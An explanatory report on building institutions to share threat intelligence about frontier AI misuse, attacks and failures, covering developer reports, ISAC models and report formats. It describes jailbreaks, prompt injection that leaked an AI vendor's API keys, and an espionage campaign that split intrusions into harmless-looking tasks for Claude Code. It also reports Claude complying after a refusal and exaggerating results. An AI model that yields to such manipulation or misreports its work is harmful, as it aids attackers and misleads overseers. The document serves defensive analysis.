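# Building institutions to share threat intelligence on frontier AI misuse and failures

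## What is shared, who holds it and why sharing falls short

Threat intelligence sharing on frontier AI is the exchange of knowledge between organisations about what goes wrong with the most capable general-purpose AI models. It covers attacks on the models, harmful uses of them, and harmful behaviour that no user asked for. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, hold part of that knowledge. Cloud companies, software makers, security firms, victims and governments hold other parts. Much of the work of building institutions in this field is bringing these parts together while they are still useful.

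In an invented case, a man asks one developer's model to build a copy of a regional bank's login page. The developer's filters catch the request, and an analyst reviews his account and closes it by evening. He registers with a second developer under a new email address and asks only for a polite customer-service script in Portuguese, an ordinary request. A third company's image model draws the logo, and a hosting company rents him a server. Eight days later, the bank's security contractor finds the page and a few hundred stolen passwords. The first developer knew what he intended, the second had his live account, the hosting company had his payment card, and the contractor knew about the victims. A call from the first developer to the second would probably have slowed him down, but no rule required one.

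Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, credits its rival OpenAI with a tip that led to one of them. OpenAI had noticed an abuser returning to its platform and told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic investigated and found an account producing Kenyan political posts in batches of fifty, written to pass for spontaneous grassroots opinion. The report also describes a case in which sharing was not enough. A platform was giving virologists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve, and its developer had built a fallback that sent the prompts Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told the affected developers and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

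### Who sees which part

A developer sees accounts, prompts and the model's answers, often early. Someone planning a propaganda campaign drafts the posts before publishing them, so the developer may catch the campaign before anything appears on social networks. But the developer can't see what happens to the material after it leaves the platform. Anthropic writes that its visibility into influence operations "ends once it's live", and that it then depends on open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting.

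Developers can be misled even by the activity they see. A Chinese studio with more than twenty dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictitious people, a second company's model to suggest replies for its paid human workers, and an image model to make the portraits. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play because the fraud lay in how the studio combined the parts. A thief who uses a company's API key, the password-like string that lets a program call a model, looks to the developer like that company. One hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. Some services also agree with customers not to record prompts, and when someone runs a downloadable model on their own machines, no developer is monitoring its use.

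Some of the work in an AI-assisted operation does not pass through a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that worked through a fake research centre. OpenAI could see the operators' use of ChatGPT, but Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local staff who did not know whom they were working for.

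Cloud companies and software makers see infrastructure, such as rented servers, sign-in records and flaws in their own products. Anthropic watched a Russian espionage group use Claude to rebuild its malware each time a security product detected it. Microsoft had already published an account in July 2026 of how the same malware reached victims through hijacked hotel Wi-Fi. A defender wants both pieces of information, to know where to look and to understand why last month's file signatures no longer match.

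Security firms and victims work from the traces an attack leaves. The useful ones are threat indicators, such as an address, an account name or a file signature, that other defenders can search for in their own systems. These traces seldom reveal whether an AI model did the work. They have also become a poorer guide to who was responsible. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat technical sophistication as a reliable sign of a state's involvement, because lone operators now reach it too. An attack on an AI system may leave few traces. In *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the programme of a May workshop held by the US standards agency NIST, James Perry of the security firm CrowdStrike calls AI infrastructure ephemeral and often unlogged. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services lists records that organisations need to start keeping before an incident, including prompt logs and a baseline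 of the model's normal behaviour.

Governments bring intelligence about who the actors are, and legal powers that no company has. Anthropic argues that developers now see threats that governments cannot. Anthropic has some interest in that conclusion, but the weapons cases in its report support it. Governments and United Nations panels have historically pieced together foreign weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic learned that a group in northern Yemen was writing rocket guidance software from the group's own sessions with Claude. Hours after a test launch failed, the group returned to Claude to work out why.

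The categories overlap. Google is a frontier developer, a cloud vendor and a security firm, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as of Google's own Gemini models. Few organisations cover that range of roles. Outsiders with no platform also hold some of the relevant information. For example, Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner.

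### Attacks, misuse and model failures

How a recipient should respond to a warning depends on the kind of problem it describes. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) describe NIST's working division between attacks on AI, in which an adversary compromises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and harm that comes from using an AI system or from its malfunction. They plan separate guidance for each, updating existing cybersecurity practice for attacks and writing new recommendations for the other harms.

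For sharing information, it helps to divide the second group again, into misuse and model failure, because only misuse has a person behind it who will move to another provider. McGregor (2026), who heads the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, put the same three-way choice to the workshop in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*: "Accidents, Security, or Misuse?"

In an attack, the AI system or its owner is the victim. One Russian-speaking criminal planted malicious instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would process, a technique called prompt injection. The system disclosed its credentials, including working API keys for several developers' models. The criminal then tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The remedy is security work, which here means cancelling the keys, isolating the system and fixing the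 vulnerability. A technical warning on the first day would have greatly helped the companies attacked on the fourth.

In misuse, a person uses a working model to cause harm, so there may be no flaw to fix. The developer bans the account, adjusts its filters and perhaps informs the police. Information about the user and his methods is the most valuable to others, since he is likely to try their systems next. The Kenya case and the invented bank fraud are both examples of misuse.

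Model failures involve no adversary, so there is no account to ban or address to block. Raunak and Cihon's examples include hallucination (confidently making things up), reward hacking (meeting the literal goal in a way nobody wanted) and flattery that encourages a user's delusions. An engineer has to reproduce the behaviour, then retrain the model, restrict it or go back to an earlier version. Other companies need to know which version, tools and instructions produced the behaviour, but this information is the scarcest. In the NIST programme, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University says current incident records give few details of the systems involved and rely on second-hand accounts.

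Some incidents fit more than one category. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so an attack on one customer's AI access became misuse of the model behind it. A jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse, is both a product flaw and a tool for misuse. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack, but they list training an uncensored model on another model's answers as misuse. It makes sense to give an incident two labels when it needs two kinds of work.

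### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field also use three other terms as if they were interchangeable: information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes them by comparing the three activities on four points. The Forum is an industry non-profit that runs a voluntary sharing agreement among its members, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

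| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, usually ahead of any particular event | After a defined event, within a set period | Immediately, while the incident unfolds |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment, repair and recovery |
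| Parties | Developers, researchers, governments, civil society | The company concerned and a regulator or oversight body | The developer's own teams, those affected, and outside help where needed |

In the bank fraud, the first developer's call to the second would have been information sharing. A notice to a regulator, if some law required one, would have been incident reporting. Closing the accounts, taking down the page and resetting the passwords is incident response. All three might involve passing on the same facts, but at different speeds and to people who need them for different purposes.

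Confusing the terms produces bad institutions. Suppose a legislature wants developers to talk to one another, so it creates a monthly threat forum that includes the regulator. Under its rules, anything a member describes there counts as knowledge of an incident, and the member then has 72 hours to file a full report on causes and effects. Now an analyst at one company notices forty new accounts asking oddly similar questions about a virus. The accounts may belong to a university course, and the quickest way to find out is to ask whether other members have seen the same pattern. But asking would start the 72-hour deadline, and she has only begun to look for a cause, so she could not explain it in time. The company's lawyer tells her to wait until she is sure, and neither the other members nor the regulator hears anything. Under an ordinary reporting law, the regulator would at least have received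 a notice once the facts met the threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum warns against this in its brief, arguing that where taking part in a sharing forum exposes members to reporting duties, they "will rationally limit what they share". It adds that deadlines that assume a finished analysis produce unreliable reports, and that a duty to report does not ensure anyone can act on the reports. The Forum has no part in mandatory reporting, and its members are the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in the narrow definitions and longer deadlines it prefers. Its case also rests on incentives and analogies with other industries, without measurements from AI. Still, the argument that members would share less holds regardless of who makes it. It supports keeping sharing separate from mandatory reporting, but gives no reason to drop mandatory reporting.

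### Why companies hold back

Companies are reluctant to share even through a well-designed channel. The Frontier Model Forum names fear of regulatory penalties and liability, and uncertainty about what the law allows a company to pass on. It also names competitive disadvantage, which probably matters least when the information concerns a common adversary and most when it concerns a model failure, since a frank report shows rivals where the product is weak. Companies also worry about their reputations. In its account of Chinese surveillance operations, Anthropic admits that Claude refused one request and then complied after further prompting, which few companies would want to publish about their own model. Sharing also costs money, because someone has to investigate, remove customers' private data and answer recipients' questions, while much of the benefit goes to others, including some who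 contribute nothing. There is also the disclosure hazard, the risk that information meant for defenders helps attackers. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Forum, refers to tools and resources too sensitive for public release for this reason. Anthropic left research techniques and most of the biological agents out of its published biology cases, and withheld the institutions' names to protect the scientists. Such caution can be entirely justified, but it can also hide any of the other motives, and an outsider will have trouble telling which is at work.

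### The order of the work

These obstacles suggest an order for the work. Participants first have to decide which information is worth exchanging and learn to write it so that someone outside their organisation can act on it. Other industries have run sharing centres for years, and their experience with membership, funding and results should inform the choice of who hosts the exchange and who may join. Members' lawyers then have to be satisfied before anyone shares sensitive information. After that, the institution can accept flaw reports from outside researchers, record incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), and decide how soon and how widely to disclose what it learns. Legal duties to report to governments apply alongside voluntary sharing, and the two need to be coordinated so that neither deprives the other of information. The last step is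 to test the arrangements against real incidents by checking whether a warning would have reached someone able to use it before the attacker did.

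## Choosing what to share and writing a report others can use

A warning is worth sending if the recipient can act on it, and different recipients can act on different information. When Anthropic shut down the fake dating apps, it published the operator's domains, a network address, the names of the apps and an outline of how they got past store review. It gave Apple and Google the specifics of how the apps passed review, along with the app publishers' identities. Publishing those specifics would have helped other fraudsters, and hardly anyone outside Apple and Google could have used them for defence. Anthropic also told other AI developers how the studio had used their models.

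### Six classes of information

The table applies the same test to the main kinds of information. The times are rough judgements.

| Class | Who can act on it | How quickly it goes stale | How sensitive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat indicators | Security teams with records to search, hosting companies, online platforms | Days to weeks | Low for a criminal's own server, higher if the account or address belongs to a victim |
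| Attacker techniques | Security teams, makers of security software, developers | Months to years | Usually low, but high if the technique relies on an unrepaired software flaw |
| Jailbreaks | Developers whose models might respond to them | When the developer retrains the model or updates its filters | High while they still work on any widely used model |
| Signs of distillation | Other developers, cloud and payment companies | Days for accounts, months for methods | High commercially, because they expose detection methods and accuse a competitor |
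| Model failures | The developer, businesses that build on the model, developers who train in similar ways | Often at the next version, though the cause may persist | Embarrassing more often than dangerous |
| Findings about dangerous capabilities | Developers, governments, defenders in the field concerned | Slowly, though a newer model may soon exceed them | Very high where the details amount to instructions |

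Indicators become outdated fastest because attackers can replace them easily. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A competitor that received only the list of banned accounts would have had little to search for.

Techniques last longer. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year against ATT&CK, a public catalogue in which the US non-profit MITRE gives each hacking technique a code. The most common techniques changed little between the first half of the year and the second. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network, but those accounts scored well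 above average on Anthropic's own risk scale. The study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for misuse in general, but they still give a security team some idea of which behaviour deserves attention first.

Investigating misuse can also reveal model failures. In a few of the dating-app exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including in conversations where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Any developer can test its own model for this failure without knowing anything about the studio.

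Findings about dangerous capabilities can change what other developers protect. Anthropic's researchers found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied conversations contain little about those subjects. A developer that guards only its biology and hacking answers against copying would want to know this, but it doesn't need the training recipe.

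### Signs of distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to covert copying on an industrial scale, and attributes campaigns since February 2026 to seven Chinese companies. It counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026, more than 23 million from Moonshot over the same months, and more than 12.1 million from DeepSeek in fourteen days of July. It is harder to establish how many of these exchanges ended up in a competitor's training data.

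Other developers have reason to want this information. When announcing the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' abilities. Anthropic also sees evidence of attacks on its competitors. It found that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was copying the hacking skills of a different American company's top model and using Claude mainly to grade the answers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the conversations.

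It is debatable whether an exchange set up for safety should police copying. Anthropic argues that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model, which is a real safety concern, but it also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its product. The best reason to share information about copying is probably that a developer that learns to recognise a reseller's accounts can catch fraudsters as well as competitors. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and the dating-app studio rented access through the same kind of reseller.

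### Whether a jailbreak works on another model

Sharing a jailbreak helps a second developer only if something similar works on its model, and the general approach often does. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that people have used role-play to get around safeguards since the first days of ChatGPT, and it still worked on Claude in 2025. Attacks on the software around a model can carry over too. The criminal who attacked some thirty AI companies found one method that worked and reused it on all of them with slight changes.

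Exact wording seems to be much less reliable. To extract Claude's reasoning, one company sent more than twelve thousand test requests, each using a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the company built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. Moonshot and DeepSeek later used a method that depended on how Anthropic's service stores reasoning between sessions, so knowing the method may be of little use to a developer whose service works differently. Safeguards also vary within one company. Zhipu's staff tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model because they judged the safeguards weaker.

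These cases suggest that a sender should describe the general approach as well as supply the exact text, so that a recipient can try variations. They don't show how often jailbreaks transfer between models. An exchange could measure this by having each member run every incoming jailbreak against its current models and report the result. After a few hundred jailbreaks, members would know how useful this kind of sharing was to them. They would also have a list of which models are vulnerable to which attacks, which they would need to guard closely.

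Even when a jailbreak works on only one model, the person using it may also misuse others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of operations that appeared to use several models. OpenAI's February 2026 report of the same title describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one.

### The fields of a report

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a checklist for this kind of report in January 2025. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) is a voluntary guide for companies working with the agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. The checklist has nine headings, from how the reporter detected the problem to who was behind it. A shorter form is enough for many warnings. In the invented bank fraud, the first developer might have sent this to the second:

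| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | On 3 March, between 10:40 and 11:15 UTC, one account asked for a copy of a named bank's login page. Our filter blocked the request and we closed the account that evening. We saw this ourselves. |
| Confidence | High that he meant to steal passwords. Low on who he is. |
| Indicators | Email address and network address used at sign-up, with times |
| Technique codes | ATT&CK T1566 (phishing), still in preparation |
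| Recommended action | Check accounts opened since 3 March from this network address. Look for requests for bank customer-service text in Portuguese. Warn the bank. |
| Handling label | TLP:AMBER |

CISA asks people filing a report whether it describes an incident, an attempt, scanning or merely suspicious activity, and whether the information came directly or through another organisation. Knowing the origin prevents double counting. If three companies pass on the same tip without saying where they got it, a recipient may take it for three independent sightings.

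CISA offers three confidence levels for attribution: unverified, speculative and confirmed. Each important claim should have its own level, because a reporter can be certain what an account did without knowing who owned it.

**Indicators.** CISA wants the dates and times when each indicator was active and what the attacker used it for. Without this information, a recipient may block an innocent customer who has since rented the same network address. Anthropic followed good practice in the dating-app list by noting that it had observed the proxy address in April 2026, five months before publication.

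**Technique codes.** CISA asks for codes from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and from ATLAS, its companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Using a model to write phishing emails belongs in ATT&CK, while planting hidden instructions for a model to read belongs in ATLAS. The codes let a recipient count and compare cases from different companies, even when investigators describe the same behaviour in different words.

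**Recommended action.** CISA's checklist has no field for what recipients should do. Its mitigation heading covers what the reporter has already done. In the bank case, a recommended action would probably be the most useful part of the report, because a search for the man's old email address would find nothing and his polite script would look ordinary to anyone not told to expect it.

For a model failure, the important details are under the checklist's heading for affected AI systems, where CISA asks for the model's name, version and task, and the tools and platforms around it. Elsewhere in the checklist, CISA asks which outside systems the model could reach directly. It also asks for the adversarial prompt and the part of the response that shows the attack succeeded. The checklist would suit many reports of model failures, but CISA did not design the channel to receive them. It puts AI safety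 topics, such as risks to human life, health or property, outside the playbook's scope.

CISA accepts incomplete reports, and other exchanges should do the same. An analyst who has just closed an account may have only twenty minutes to write a warning, and might put it off until the following week if the form requires answers under nine headings.

### Handling labels and machine-readable formats

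The Traffic Light Protocol tells a recipient how far a report may travel. It has five labels:

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** allows sharing within the recipient's organisation, with people who need to know.
- **TLP:AMBER** also allows sharing with the organisation's clients who need to know.
- **TLP:GREEN** allows sharing within the wider community but not publicly.
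- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit.

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the report more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender. In the bank case, TLP:AMBER might leave the second developer unsure whether it may warn the bank, which is not its client, so it helps if the sender gives that permission in the report. The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own. They also don't cover how a recipient may use the information internally. For example, a developer that receives a jailbreak marked TLP:RED might want to train a filter on it and put that filter into a public product. Members of an exchange should agree in advance on which uses are allowed.

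Security teams handle too many indicators to copy them by hand. STIX, or Structured Threat Information Expression, is a standard format for describing threats so that software can read them. It has separate objects for an indicator, a piece of malware, a technique, a campaign and a threat actor, and records the links between them. An indicator can include a confidence score, an expiry date and a handling label. TAXII, or Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information, is the companion protocol for sending these objects between computers. A member's security software can collect new indicators from a TAXII server every few minutes and start searching for them without anyone reading a report.

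This works well for the network address in the bank case but badly for the rest. The current version, STIX 2.1, dates from 2021 and has no standard object for a prompt, a system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model), a model version or a refusal. A sender can put them in a free-text note or define an extension, but the recipient's software will not be able to process the extension unless both sides have agreed on it. Matching is also a problem, because STIX patterns suit things that software can compare exactly, such as a file signature, and an attacker can reword a jailbreak without changing what it does. A useful format for AI threats would probably include a test that the recipient can run on its own model, with a description of what counts as success.

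### The Claude Code espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows what happens when a report leaves out some of these fields. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, a tool that lets its model write and run software. Anthropic attributes the group to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

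The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing the code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities.

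Other developers could act on much of this by looking for users who claim to be security testers, series of harmless-looking tasks that add up to an intrusion, and accounts sending several requests a second. Security teams at ordinary companies got less, learning only that the attackers relied on common open-source tools, and that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. Anthropic published no technique codes, and no address, domain or file signature to search for.

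Security practitioners complained at once. The security news site CyberScoop reported criticism from the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who said the report had no indicators of compromise (IOCs), the usual name for threat indicators, and described only off-the-shelf techniques. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who wrote that Anthropic "didn't give defenders a single IOC". The complaint is fair when applied to the public report. A company that feared it was also a target could not use the report to check, and outside researchers could not use it to test Anthropic's attribution. Anthropic did share information with affected organisations and industry partners, so indicators may have reached the people who needed them most. And if Beaumont is right that the techniques were ordinary, existing security products had some chance of catching them without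 new indicators.

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues reported that the group had used thirty techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Yet the group had the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, largely because its software let Claude chain the steps together and decide what to do next. All 13,873 actions in the study fitted somewhere in the ATT&CK catalogue, but ATT&CK has no code for that kind of autonomy, so a report containing only the codes would have made the most dangerous group in the data look average. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is discussing new categories with MITRE. Until those exist, a reporter has to describe in plain words how much the model did on its own.

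Anthropic's September 2026 report gives defenders more to use. It provides indicators for several of its hacking cases and names the Russian espionage group's malware. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts.

OpenAI's recent reports are closer to case histories. The October 2026 report covers a Russian and an Iranian influence operation, and describes the actor, the methods, the operators' internal reporting and the impact of each. This format suits propaganda campaigns because journalists and social networks are often the ones who can act on them. Antoniuk reports that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, which gives editors a reason to distrust the next leak. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) shows a photograph of a data centre beside the AI-edited version that a probably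 fake account posted on X, which gives social networks an image to search for.

Google publishes its findings for everyone, most recently in the November 2026 update from Google Threat Intelligence Group. iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025* reports that the company makes indicators available separately to registered users. This lets defenders search the data without Google printing it in the report, though registration is a weak barrier if anyone can register.

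Public reports also arrive late, sometimes months after the developer has banned the accounts. Readers can still learn from the techniques by then, but many of the addresses will no longer be in use. Developers have to share indicators such as addresses earlier, through private channels.

### Removing personal data from prompts

Prompts often contain other people's data. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own users' conversations into Claude. These conversations, in at least a dozen languages, included names, email addresses and company information from hundreds of people. One request that DeepSeek passed on exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. If Anthropic had sent those prompts to other developers as evidence of distillation, it would have spread that data further.

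Removing sensitive data from a prompt usually takes several steps. Software first finds data with a regular form, such as email addresses, card numbers and access keys. A language model or an analyst then looks for names and for details that identify someone indirectly, such as a job title in a small town. The sender replaces all of this with consistent placeholders, so that "Person 1" remains the same person throughout, and somebody checks the result. The sender can also hash account details, which turns an email address, for example, into a fixed string of characters that is hard to reverse. The recipient hashes its own customers' addresses and looks for a match. Hashing misses the match if one character differs, and it protects phone numbers poorly because an attacker can hash every possible number.

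Summarising removes more. Guru and colleagues extracted techniques from a summary of each account's activity and anonymised the results. That is good enough for counting techniques, but a developer can't test its model on a summary. Changing even a few words of a jailbreak may stop it from working, so the sender has to test the cleaned version again before sharing it.

A report needs some personal data to be useful. Without the bank's name, the second developer in the invented case cannot warn the bank, and without the suspect's network address it has much less to search for. But if the suspect had been using a stolen API key, the account details would have identified a victim instead of him. An analyst has to decide case by case what to keep, and cleaning a long conversation in a language nobody on the team reads may take days. It usually makes sense to check whose the indicators are, send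 them the same evening, and send the cleaned prompt later.

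## What existing sharing centres teach about members, money and results

Banks, state governments and social media companies already exchange threat information through dedicated organisations, some of which have published figures on participation and results. The best-known kind is the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a member organisation that serves a single industry.

ISACs go back to the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998). President Clinton told officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to create a private centre that would gather reports, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest. He left the design to the companies. The directive suggested borrowing from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and giving the centre technical expertise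 but no regulatory or police role. It described a single centre, but industries built separate ones. Telecommunications companies already had a coordinating body, which became their ISAC in early 2000, according to NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee. Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001) reported that nineteen information technology companies announced the fourth centre in January 2001.

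### How the banks' centre handles a warning

The financial industry's centre, FS-ISAC, admits only regulated financial firms and their trade associations as members. Its 2022 *Operating Rules* bar regulators from using its channels, except for staff who need the information to protect their own agency's systems. A bank can therefore ask other banks about an attack without its supervisor reading the question.

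FS-ISAC sets annual dues by a firm's exposure to cyber risk, using criteria such as assets and revenue. Members in the top tier get unlimited accounts on the alert platform, while those in one of the lower tiers get ten and pay extra for automated feeds. US community banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets can sign up to receive only critical warnings. The dues also pay for threat briefings twice a month, help during incidents, and exercises in which members rehearse responding to a large attack.

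Suppose the regional bank in the invented fraud case is a member. Its analyst logs in to the alert platform, SHARE, and enters the fake page's address, when it was active and how the fraud worked. If she doesn't choose a handling label, the report defaults to TLP:AMBER. Software confirms that the report comes from a member, extracts the indicators and checks them against commercial databases and earlier reports. An FS-ISAC analyst then assesses the report and turns it into an alert, which leaves out the bank's name unless the bank agrees to be named.

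The alert goes to groups of members chosen by tier, region and interest. At a second bank, security software collects the address from the automated feed and finds that four employees have visited the page. The bank resets their passwords, and its analyst asks in the members' chat whether anyone has seen a similar page in Spanish. FS-ISAC has staff who liaise with CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but it gives those agencies a member's information only with the member's explicit permission and without naming the member.

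The alert probably wouldn't reach either of the AI developers whose models the man used. They can't become members of FS-ISAC, and a bank may share an AMBER alert only with its own staff and with service providers bound by contract to keep it confidential. An exchange for AI developers would therefore need its own link to FS-ISAC.

### Why a member gains by taking without giving

In a hypothetical group of three AI developers, each discovers one useful warning a month. Preparing a warning for the others costs $20,000 in analysts' and lawyers' time, and each warning received saves the recipient $15,000. The table shows each developer's monthly gain or loss.

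| | Developer that shares | Developer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| All three share | +$10,000 | |
| Two share | −$5,000 | +$30,000 |
| One shares | −$20,000 | +$15,000 |
| None shares | | $0 |

All three developers do better when everyone shares than when nobody does. But each developer saves $20,000 by withholding its own warning, whatever the other two do. Once one withholds, the other two are losing money by sharing and have reason to stop as well.

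The problem can arise even when sharing costs nothing. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security, weighing the cost against the expected loss from a breach. In the simplest version, a firm's protection depends on its own spending plus the fraction of the other firm's spending that reaches it as information. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million alone, and an enforced agreement makes each share half of what it learns. Each then spends about $6.7 million and receives information equivalent to another $3.3 million of spending, so both are as secure as before for a third less money.

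In the general version, sharing can raise or lower a firm's security. Shared information lets the firm reach its old level of protection while spending less. If another dollar of spending at that point would prevent more than a dollar of expected losses, the firm keeps spending and ends up more secure. If not, it stops sooner and ends up less secure. Its total costs, spending plus expected losses, fall either way.

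These gains depend on someone enforcing the agreement. When Gordon and colleagues let each of two firms choose how much to share, the only stable outcome was for neither to share anything. If the first firm shares more, the second cuts its spending and has less to share in return, which leaves the first worse off. They also cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said they notified an ISAC after a security incident.

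Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two competing firms sell similar products, and customers buy more when they believe the industry is getting safer. Information from one firm then makes the other's investment in security more worthwhile, so sharing and security spending rise together. Sharing is also more valuable to larger firms and in more competitive industries. Competition has this effect because sharing raises demand for the competitor's product, which lets the competitor charge more and puts less pressure on the first firm to cut its own price.

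The result depends on customers' extra confidence benefiting both firms, and on one firm's better security not drawing too many customers away from the other. If sharing reduces demand for the competitor's product, neither firm shares. If the information lowers a competitor's cost on every sale, the competitor can cut prices, which can again give firms a reason to withhold information. Even when firms in the model share, they share less than would be best for society. Sharing also risks leaks. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a case in which someone intercepted documents from CERT, a US centre for reporting software flaws, and posted the details of a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product to a public mailing list.

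Both papers are theoretical, and frontier AI has features of both. A tested jailbreak replaces some of the recipient's own spending on testing. A warning about a fraudster is useless unless the recipient has someone to search its accounts, so it makes hiring that person more worthwhile. A scandal at one developer might make people distrust all AI models, which would give its competitors a reason to help prevent it, or it might send the developer's customers to those competitors.

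### Rules that change the incentive

An exchange can require each member to contribute and charge those that don't. In the three-developer example, a $25,000 charge would be enough to make sharing the better choice. A developer that withheld its warning while the others shared would keep $5,000 of its $30,000 gain, less than the $10,000 it would get by sharing.

The host can enforce sharing without fines by sending warnings only to contributors. A developer that withholds then gets nothing, so all three have reason to keep sharing once they have started. Getting them to start is harder, because with only two contributors, each spends $20,000 for warnings worth $15,000, and neither wants to begin without the third. The host could solve this by supplying its own warnings from the first day, using staff research or government sources.

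Tiered access is a milder form of the same rule. If non-contributors received a late, shortened version of each warning, worth perhaps $4,000, a developer that held back would gain $8,000 and still do better by sharing. But cutting off a member also leaves its users, and the people its model could harm, less protected, so urgent warnings should go to everyone. FS-ISAC does roughly this for its smallest participants. Its tiers depend on a firm's type and size, and submission is voluntary, but it considers how actively members share when choosing who sits on its regional threat committees.

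Gordon and colleagues propose a more exact remedy, in which the exchange would charge each member for the losses that breaches cause the other members and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. Each member would then care about the others' losses as much as its own. However, the exchange would have to verify those losses, and competing AI developers seem unlikely to let it inspect their accounts.

A duty to contribute can also produce worthless contributions. If members have to submit ten reports a month, the easiest way to comply is to submit ten trivial ones. FS-ISAC guards against this by counting publicly available information as a submission only if the member can connect it to something that happened at its own firm.

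### Automated Indicator Sharing

In 2016, under a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, the US government began Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free system that requires almost no effort from its users. It sends threat indicators between the computers of companies, government agencies and foreign partners. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the department's internal watchdog, has reviewed AIS several times. These figures come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The indicator count includes a smaller category, defensive measures.

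| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

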